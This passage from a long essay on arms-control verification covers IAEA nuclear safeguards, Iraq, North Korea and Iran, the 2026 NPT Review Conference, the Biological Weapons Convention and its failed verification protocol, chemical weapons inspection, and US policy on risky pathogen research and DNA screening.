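where B is the stock at the beginning, I is what came in, O is what went out, and E is the stock at the end. Inspectors compare the books with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera over a storage pool records anyone moving fuel. As long as both work, inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

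The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it should notice. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. The less work the material would still need before it could be used in a bomb, the sooner the IAEA aims to detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
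|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some critics think the plutonium figure is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

These goals are realistic for most reactors, whose fuel comes in pieces that inspectors can count. They are much harder to meet in a large reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5% of years when nothing is stolen, the IAEA would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.65 standard deviations). It would then have a 95% chance of noticing a theft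 only if the thief took at least 263 kg or so, which is 33 significant quantities. Balancing the accounts monthly would lower this to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also has to rely on seals, cameras and inspectors who stay on site.

Safeguards can detect a diversion of nuclear material but cannot prevent it. If the inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

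### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. But after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began to enrich uranium, partly at a research centre where inspectors were checking other buildings. Miller judges that Iraq was probably a few years from a crude bomb when its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme.

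Iraq's nuclear accounts could be correct but incomplete. American intelligence had also misjudged how Iraq might pursue a bomb. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no Iraqi weapons programme and that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement. Countries that sign it must declare their uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing, and research related to nuclear fuel, even if no nuclear material is present. Inspectors may visit more places, often with only a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium that a country may have failed to clean up.

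More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. Others, including Brazil and Egypt, have not, partly because they see no reason to accept more inspection while the nuclear states keep their arsenals. The protocol makes secret nuclear work riskier but doesn't rule it out. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, who found that most countries that developed gas centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

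### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Miller counts seventeen countries that have sought the bomb since 1954, and only seven of them got it.

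North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty, left it and then tested a nuclear weapon. It joined in 1985 but kept its reactors secret from the IAEA until 1992. The agency then concluded that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw, but it suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. The next year it froze its plutonium production in exchange for help with energy and a promise of power reactors. That deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and said it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had uncovered the plutonium problem long before the test, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop North Korea.

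Kennedy's number is a poor measure of the treaty's success. He was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, but they did a good deal to prevent it. Countries that did not want a bomb also had little reason to refuse to sign. Sweden, for example, had considered building one for years but had largely given up the idea by the time it signed.

Alliances probably explain part of the record. Neil Narang, a political scientist, found that non-nuclear countries were less likely to seek their own nuclear weapons when their alliances with a nuclear power were more precise and institutionalised. Japan and West Germany could have built a bomb but relied on American protection instead. Protection also gave the United States leverage. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to stop their weapons programmes. Many poorer countries had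 neither the industry to build a bomb nor an enemy that seemed to justify the cost.

Governments have also used force against nuclear programmes, with mixed results. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the programmes they attacked were peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. The attack on Osirak delayed one route to a bomb, but Iraq then pursued another that was harder for outsiders to see.

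The treaty still mattered under these explanations. A country that had signed the NPT could not openly claim a right to build a bomb, which made American pressure more effective, and inspectors reassured its neighbours. But the treaty alone was seldom enough to restrain a country that felt seriously threatened and had no reliable protector.

### Iran after the strikes

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, far above what ordinary power reactors use. This stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran to 3.67%, but the United States abandoned it in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to higher levels. Iran denied that it wanted a bomb. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes, so the dispute was largely about Iran's intentions. The consultants of 1946 had warned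 that inspectors would have to guess at a country's intentions.

On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States later joined. TRT World's *IAEA* reports that Iranian officials have blamed the agency for providing a justification for the attacks. Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. They have never seen it, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is.

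Inspectors later returned to other Iranian sites but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

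Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the uranium is, but that does not prove that Iran has diverted any. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, refused to admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested the IAEA probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Soviet leaders had a similar reason to fear Baruch's survey in 1946.

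Supporters of the strikes can fairly argue that inspectors only watched while Iran accumulated material for ten bombs. Critics can fairly reply that the IAEA knew the size of the stock to within a fraction of a kilogram and lost track of it because of the bombing. Other governments may conclude that enriching to 60% invites an attack, or that opening their plants to inspectors will not protect them from one. The second conclusion would do more damage to safeguards.

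### The 2026 Review Conference and the end of New START

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third consecutive failure. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that there had never been three in a row before, although the delegates came very close to agreement.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the main obstacle as the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Every non-nuclear party to the treaty has already promised this. But the United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran objected to being singled out and to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, saw there was no consensus and never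 put the draft to a decision.

The five nuclear states quarrelled in public about one another's arsenals and nuclear testing, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. This fits the historians' view that the nuclear powers share an interest in the two-tier order even when they are rivals. They did not get everything they wanted, because most other countries resisted an American attempt to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

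The NPT and its obligations remain in force after a failed review conference. But the conferences are the main occasion on which non-nuclear states can hold the five nuclear-weapon states to Article VI, and the next one is not until 2031. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that verbal support for the treaty is still strong but that governments do little to act on it.

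The nuclear states' best evidence that they were honouring Article VI was the series of limits on American and Russian arsenals. The last of these, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026).

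Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refused, arguing at the Review Conference that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

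Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev made the same declaration in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles.

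## The ban on biological weapons

In 1972, governments agreed to ban biological weapons completely, in the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. They did so even though nobody can track germs the way inspectors track plutonium, by weighing it and comparing the result with a country's records. Germs occur in nature, and a laboratory can grow them from a small sample. The convention has no inspectors. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reports 189 member states.

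### An offence defined by purpose

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member state may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease. The article also bans weapons designed to deliver germs or toxins. Members had nine months to destroy any banned items they held, and they may not help anyone else acquire them. Article X gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, much like Article IV of the NPT.

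The drafters defined the offence by its purpose because doctors and vaccine makers also have to study nearly every germ that could serve as a weapon. A ban on the germs themselves would have stopped that work, and a government could have evaded a list of banned germs by choosing one that wasn't on it. Britain's Royal Society later advised against trying to list all possible agents. A purpose test also covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972.

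The disadvantage of a ban based on purpose is that the same flask of germs can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. A country may keep dangerous germs to test its defences, and an outsider has to judge whether the kind and amount fit that explanation. The convention doesn't mention research, so a government can do much of the work towards a weapon before it clearly breaks the rule.

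A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained.

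### Revulsion and doubtful military value

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but not their possession. The preamble of the 1972 convention calls the use of germs "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Nixon had used the same words about chemical weapons in November 1969, when he also warned that germ warfare might have uncontrollable consequences. Communist governments appealed to the same feeling. From 1949 the Soviet Union falsely accused the United States of germ warfare, most famously in Korea, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. This propaganda relied on people around the world finding such weapons abhorrent.

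In private, American officials talked mostly about usefulness, and public revulsion affected their decision as a political problem. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council summarised the case for the president's advisers. Germs were cheap and could kill over a huge area, but their effects were hard to predict or confine. An attack might go unnoticed for days, so retaliation in kind would come too late, and in an all-out nuclear war germs would probably be redundant. The staff judged the political damage from keeping a full arsenal unacceptable, with no military advantage to offset it. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favoured keeping only defensive research.

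The biologist Matthew Meselson had also given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use. The National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, adds that the administration urgently wanted to answer public criticism that the Vietnam War had sharpened. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally.

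Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* offers a more cynical explanation. Secret American trials had shown that germs could kill on a large scale, and Nixon may have wanted to persuade poorer countries that a cheap rival to the atomic bomb was not worth having. However, the council's staff expressed the same doubts about the weapons' military value in a top-secret paper, so the doubts were probably sincere. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal, and a government without one might have reached a different conclusion.

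Britain made agreement easier by separating biological weapons from chemical ones. Its draft treaty of July 1969 covered only biological weapons, whereas the Soviet Union wanted to ban both in the same document. Many armies held chemical weapons to deter others from using them and would not give them up without reliable checks. The Soviet Union dropped its demand in March 1971, and Article IX of the convention only commits the parties to continue negotiating about chemical weapons. The cloning negotiators later failed to separate their issues in this way. In December 1971 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to none, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate, and China called the convention a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons.

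The British and Soviet drafts both relied on complaints rather than inspections. The British minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that no inspection in advance could guarantee that nobody was secretly making biological weapons (Hansard, 1969). In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon in 1971 that effective inspection would be extraordinarily intrusive for the Americans as well as the Soviets. He reported that all agencies considered complaints "the only attainable system and hence adequate" for weapons of questionable use. This reasoning was flawed, since the only attainable system could still fail. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it would lose nothing by binding others to do the same.

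Both sides of the agreement professed a moral objection to biological weapons, but each had reason to keep the truce only while it thought the weapons had little military use. New techniques could change that assessment.

### The Soviet programme

At about the time Nixon ended the American programme, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger one based on new biotechnology (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet Union violated the convention while serving as one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies. The programme ran for nearly two decades. It included five military facilities and nearly fifty institutes and factories, many hidden in the civilian health, farming and drug industries, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

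Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose findings appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, report that in the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret programme. They call this "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced existing Soviet suspicions. An inspectorate might have let the Americans show that they had stopped.

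In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, and also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. The suspicion about Sverdlovsk proved correct, but independent scientists traced much of the yellow rain to bee droppings. Because there were no inspectors to send, governments could argue about both charges for years without resolving either.

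A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign minister, the defence minister and the Politburo member in charge of military industry discussed how to keep concealing it while Mikhail Gorbachev was promoting openness. In 1991 British and American experts visited several of the institutes and left convinced that the defector was right. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end, but Russia never let foreign experts into its main military laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think parts of the programme may survive there.

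### How much did the norm achieve?

Apart from the Soviet programme, investigators have confirmed substantial state programmes only in Iraq and South Africa since the convention took effect in 1975. The United States also accuses North Korea of having one. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not become widespread, as many commentators had feared they would. He gives the convention much of the credit.

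The small number of known programmes is weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders may have missed others. Without defectors, the Soviet programme might have stayed hidden much longer. Most governments also had little use for a weapon that could infect their own troops, so they may have held back more for military reasons than because of the norm. The norm also did not stop the Soviet Union, which had the greatest means of any party to break it.

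The ban did stop governments from having biological weapons openly. No government today claims a right to them, whereas most countries with nuclear weapons openly acknowledge having them. Secrecy also removes much of a weapon's value, because an arsenal that a government denies having can do little to deter an enemy or impress a neighbour. To keep its program secret, the Soviet Union had to maintain a vast civilian cover and lie for years. Even without inspections, the ban thus made biological weapons less attractive to undecided governments, but other countries had to rely largely on spies and defectors to find any government determined to build them.

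Iraq offers some evidence of what inspectors can add. It had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War left it little choice. The Security Council then gave inspectors far stronger powers than any treaty does. Iraq denied having had an offensive programme until July 1995, when it admitted to one after inspectors confronted it with import records showing it had bought far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. It admitted more after a senior official defected that August. Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological programme, but in Iraq this took four years, even after the country's defeat.

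### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1986 the convention's members agreed to a voluntary yearly exchange of information about their laboratories and outbreaks of disease, but for decades fewer than half took part in a typical year. In 1994, after experts had studied possible ways to verify compliance, a conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding addition to the convention.

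By spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete text. Each country would have declared its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and some other sites. A new organisation would have made random visits to declared sites and cleared up questions about the declarations. It could also have investigated a suspected violation at a member's request.

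On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft and said further changes could not fix it. He argued it would not detect or deter cheating, since a weapons programme could look like a legitimate laboratory. He also said it would endanger the secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies and of government laboratories working on defences.

The objection about detection has some merit. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, hides weapons work in one of them, and receives five random visits a year. The chance that inspectors visit that site is 5% in any year and about 40% over ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the staff may have cleaned up before the inspectors arrive. The government could also leave the site off its list.

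Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every cheat. A cheating government would have to either declare its site and risk a visit, or hide it and risk exposure. An undeclared site would be a violation whatever its staff claimed to be doing there. The planners of 1946 had wanted to treat unlicensed uranium mines as the same kind of warning. To protect secrets, the draft allowed hosts to cover equipment and limit what visitors saw.

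But each safeguard for secrets makes detection harder, so no redrafting could have fully satisfied both American objections. Kissinger had described the same dilemma thirty years earlier. The underlying dispute was whether modest checks were better than none. Supporters thought the checks would build confidence over time, while the Bush administration feared they would create false confidence.

In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and, from commercially available equipment, a small production plant, to learn what an enemy could do. Officials called the projects defensive. The United States clearly had secrets to protect from visiting inspectors, but its officials would have been unlikely to accept the same explanation from Iran.

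Russia, Iran and several developing countries also stood in the way of an agreement. Russia wanted lists and threshold quantities that others feared would weaken the purpose test, while Iran and the developing countries wanted fewer controls on exports of biological equipment. Mahley's rejection of the protocol kept these governments from having to decide whether to accept it. The talks stopped in August without an agreed text, and later attempts to restart them also failed (Mathews, 2022, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*). That December the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate altogether, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year.

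### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

Governments completed the separate treaty on chemical weapons in 1992, and it took effect in 1997.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Voluntary in practice | Compulsory, for weapons and much of the civilian industry |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits to declared sites; any member can request one elsewhere at short notice |
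| Permanent staff | A handful, in Geneva | About 500, in The Hague |
| Destruction of stocks | No outside checks | Inspectors confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines the offence by purpose, yet it allows inspections, so a purpose test does not rule them out. Its lists of chemicals determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go, but an unlisted poison is still illegal if someone makes it as a weapon.

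Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones because an army needs them in bulk. The United States held about 30,000 tons in 1969, and both the stocks and the factories that made them were hard to hide. Many chemical weapons also require particular ingredients with few other uses. Biological stocks decay and need regular replacement, but a country can start again from a small sample, using equipment common in hospitals, breweries and vaccine plants.

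The two industries also reacted differently. American chemical companies helped negotiators design the inspections and tested them at their own plants, because they wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and avoid a patchwork of trade restrictions. Drug and biotechnology companies had more to lose from an inspection, since a single strain of microbe or a production method can be worth a fortune.

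Military usefulness mattered as well. A 1970s American policy paper in the State Department archives argued that verification should depend on how useful a weapon is, so a chemical treaty needed more checks than the biological one. Governments had used gas in the First World War and again in the 1980s, when Iraq attacked Iran, and they would not give up a proven weapon without inspections. They could accept a ban on biological weapons without inspectors largely because they expected to lose little if someone cheated.

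The end of the Cold War also helped, but it does not fully explain the contrast, because the biological protocol failed in the same decade of improved relations.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared stocks of chemical weapons, eleven years after the final deadline. Inspectors have had less success with weapons that governments concealed. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. No member has ever requested a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The chemical inspectorate thus has the same weakness that nuclear safeguards had in Iraq before 1991.

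### The working group of 2022-2026

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on their agenda after 21 years. They created a working group that decides by consensus, and asked it to design two permanent bodies, one to advise on new science and one to help poorer countries benefit from peaceful biology. Many developing countries complain that rich ones withhold equipment despite Article X, and will accept the science body only in return for the one that helps them.

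Dando and Whitby (2025), who had worked in civil society to strengthen the convention almost thirty years earlier, thought rapid progress was unlikely in the international climate of the time. In 2025 the group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, turned its discussions into a draft report, but the members did not adopt it that year. That September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using a verification system based on AI. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes the progress at the group's February 2026 session as modest.

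In August, Iran and Russia still had objections, and American delegates questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. Delegates also had not settled which decisions should require consensus. By the end of that session they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were, because no agreed paragraph counts until the whole report passes. Even a complete report would set up only the two bodies and further talks on what verification might involve, not inspections.

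The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement the process could implode and return members to where they stood in 2021. Some delegates now wonder whether to work through the Geneva Protocol instead. It has no counterpart to Article X, so they could avoid the quarrel over sharing technology, but it prohibits only the use of biological weapons and provides no way to check who is making them.

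## Rules for dangerous biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't regulate civilian research, although a laboratory with peaceful aims can start an epidemic by accident or publish results that help someone else cause one. Scientists and the agencies that fund them have written most of the rules for this research. Their best-known early attempt to set rules began in 1974, two years after governments agreed on the convention.

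### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s researchers learned to put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had assessed the danger. As far as anyone knows, nobody defied the request.

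About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They could not measure the risks of experiments that nobody had done, so they matched the precautions to their estimates of the risk. Work with little apparent risk needed only standard good practice, while riskier work needed specially built laboratories. For many experiments, scientists would also have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. A few experiments would stay on hold. Lawyers had warned the participants that an accident could lead to lawsuits. On the last day, nearly everyone supported the plan.

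In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that its grantees had to follow. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the early fears were exaggerated, and by the early 1980s most recombinant experiments needed no special approval.

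The organisers had kept two subjects off the agenda: the ethics of altering human genes and the use of the technique in weapons. This made agreement much easier, because biologists could support sealed laboratories whether they thought it wrong to redesign people or looked forward to it. The remaining disagreement was largely about facts, among people who shared an interest in getting back to work.

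The omission also had drawbacks. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building its new weapons programme, which no rule about accidents could restrain. CRISPR revived the debate over the ethics of altering human genes forty years later, and scientists again began with safety. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private, and Jasanoff and Hurlbut later made a similar objection about genome editing.

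In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents with no expertise in the field. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. This suggests that the scientists' safety rules were not much too loose. It is little evidence of whether the public would have decided differently on the excluded subjects, because the council had asked the panel only about risks to health.

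The guidelines still apply, but the NIH wants to replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy for all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. The policy would cover naturally occurring human pathogens even if nobody had altered their genes, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026).

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Both teams had NIH funding and had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers.

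In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members feared that a hostile state or a careless laboratory might recreate a virus capable of killing millions. Supporters of full publication replied that vaccine researchers needed the details and that health officials could use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also doubted that the details would stay secret, because Fouchier had presented his results at a conference and many people had seen the manuscripts.

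The board wanted the government to give the full papers to people who legitimately needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do this. Someone would have had to choose among hundreds of laboratories and health ministries, and decide what to do if one of them passed the details on. Export controls generally exempt published research, but the withheld parts would have been unpublished, so the researchers might have needed a licence to send them abroad.

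Selective sharing also raised a question of fairness. In 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Only in 2011 had governments agreed on a system for sharing both samples and benefits. Countries would have had good reason to object if they supplied viruses but could not see what researchers learned from them.

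In February 2012 a WHO meeting, attended mostly by influenza experts, concluded that selective sharing was impractical and that the papers should appear in full after a delay. The American board met again in March to consider revised versions and new information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

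Most of the board changed their minds within four months, so their disagreement with the researchers was probably more about facts than values. But practical obstacles also mattered, because when the papers reached the board, there was no vetting body, legal basis or agreement with other countries to support a middle course. The board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding details from nearly everybody.

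Influenza researchers had meanwhile stopped this kind of work voluntarily and did not resume until January 2013. The next month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government published new rules for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens. Officials increasingly tried to decide before an experiment began whether it should go ahead, because refusing to fund work is easier than hiding its results.

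### Federal money for gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, but the disputed kind could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. American policy on it has changed repeatedly.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stops new federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
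| December 2017 | Review framework | Ends the pause; the health department reviews the riskiest proposals one by one |
| May 2024 | Broader framework | Extends special review to more pathogens and experiments |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspends funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and orders new rules |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Prohibits federal funding of work with any of seven outcomes, if it could seriously harm society |

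The 2014 pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. Scientists then tried to calculate the risk and reached very different results. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on transmissible, virulent influenza would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths a year on average. The average was high because a pandemic, though very unlikely, would kill so many people. Fouchier, using different assumptions about his own laboratory's precautions, estimated that such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. With estimates so far apart, a reviewer's decision could easily depend on their attitude to unlikely catastrophes.

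Critics of the 2017 framework objected that officials reviewed only a handful of projects, and in secret. The 2024 policy that replaced it was broader than the framework but narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not receive detailed information about risky projects.

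On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered its replacement. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported tighter rules, while other researchers feared that the order's vague wording would stop useful, low-risk work. The new rules appeared more than ten months after the order's deadline.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires researchers to judge their own proposals first. They cannot receive federal money for work that aims at one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. If it is unclear whether a project falls under this ban,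 a committee at the researcher's institution assesses it and a single national review body advises the funder, normally within 90 days. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs according to their intended use, but the American policy mainly restricts experiments according to what they could produce. A scientist's good intentions therefore do not make prohibited work acceptable under the policy. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it and says that experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's could no longer get federal money.

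How much research the policy covers depends largely on the phrase about societal consequences. One of the seven outcomes is any change in which hosts an agent can infect, which could describe a great deal of ordinary research. The policy gives examples of serious consequences, such as a surge in hospital admissions, but sets no threshold. Lipsitch told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In September RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt defined criteria.

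The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). It could cite the 40 projects the government paused in 2025. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause will last until the NIH sets its own requirements.

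The policy also leaves large gaps. It states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but it can only withhold federal money. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Universities with federal life-science grants must at least report such work. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a country or organisation that the government lists as a concern.

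### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that screen DNA orders can check the customer as well as the sequence. Someone who wants to turn a published genome into a virus usually needs physical DNA, which these companies can refuse to sell.

Screening was voluntary at first. The US government issued guidance in 2010, and companies developed common standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House science office (OSTP) told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. The executive order of May 2025 set the framework aside, and the replacement did not appear until 5 November 2026.

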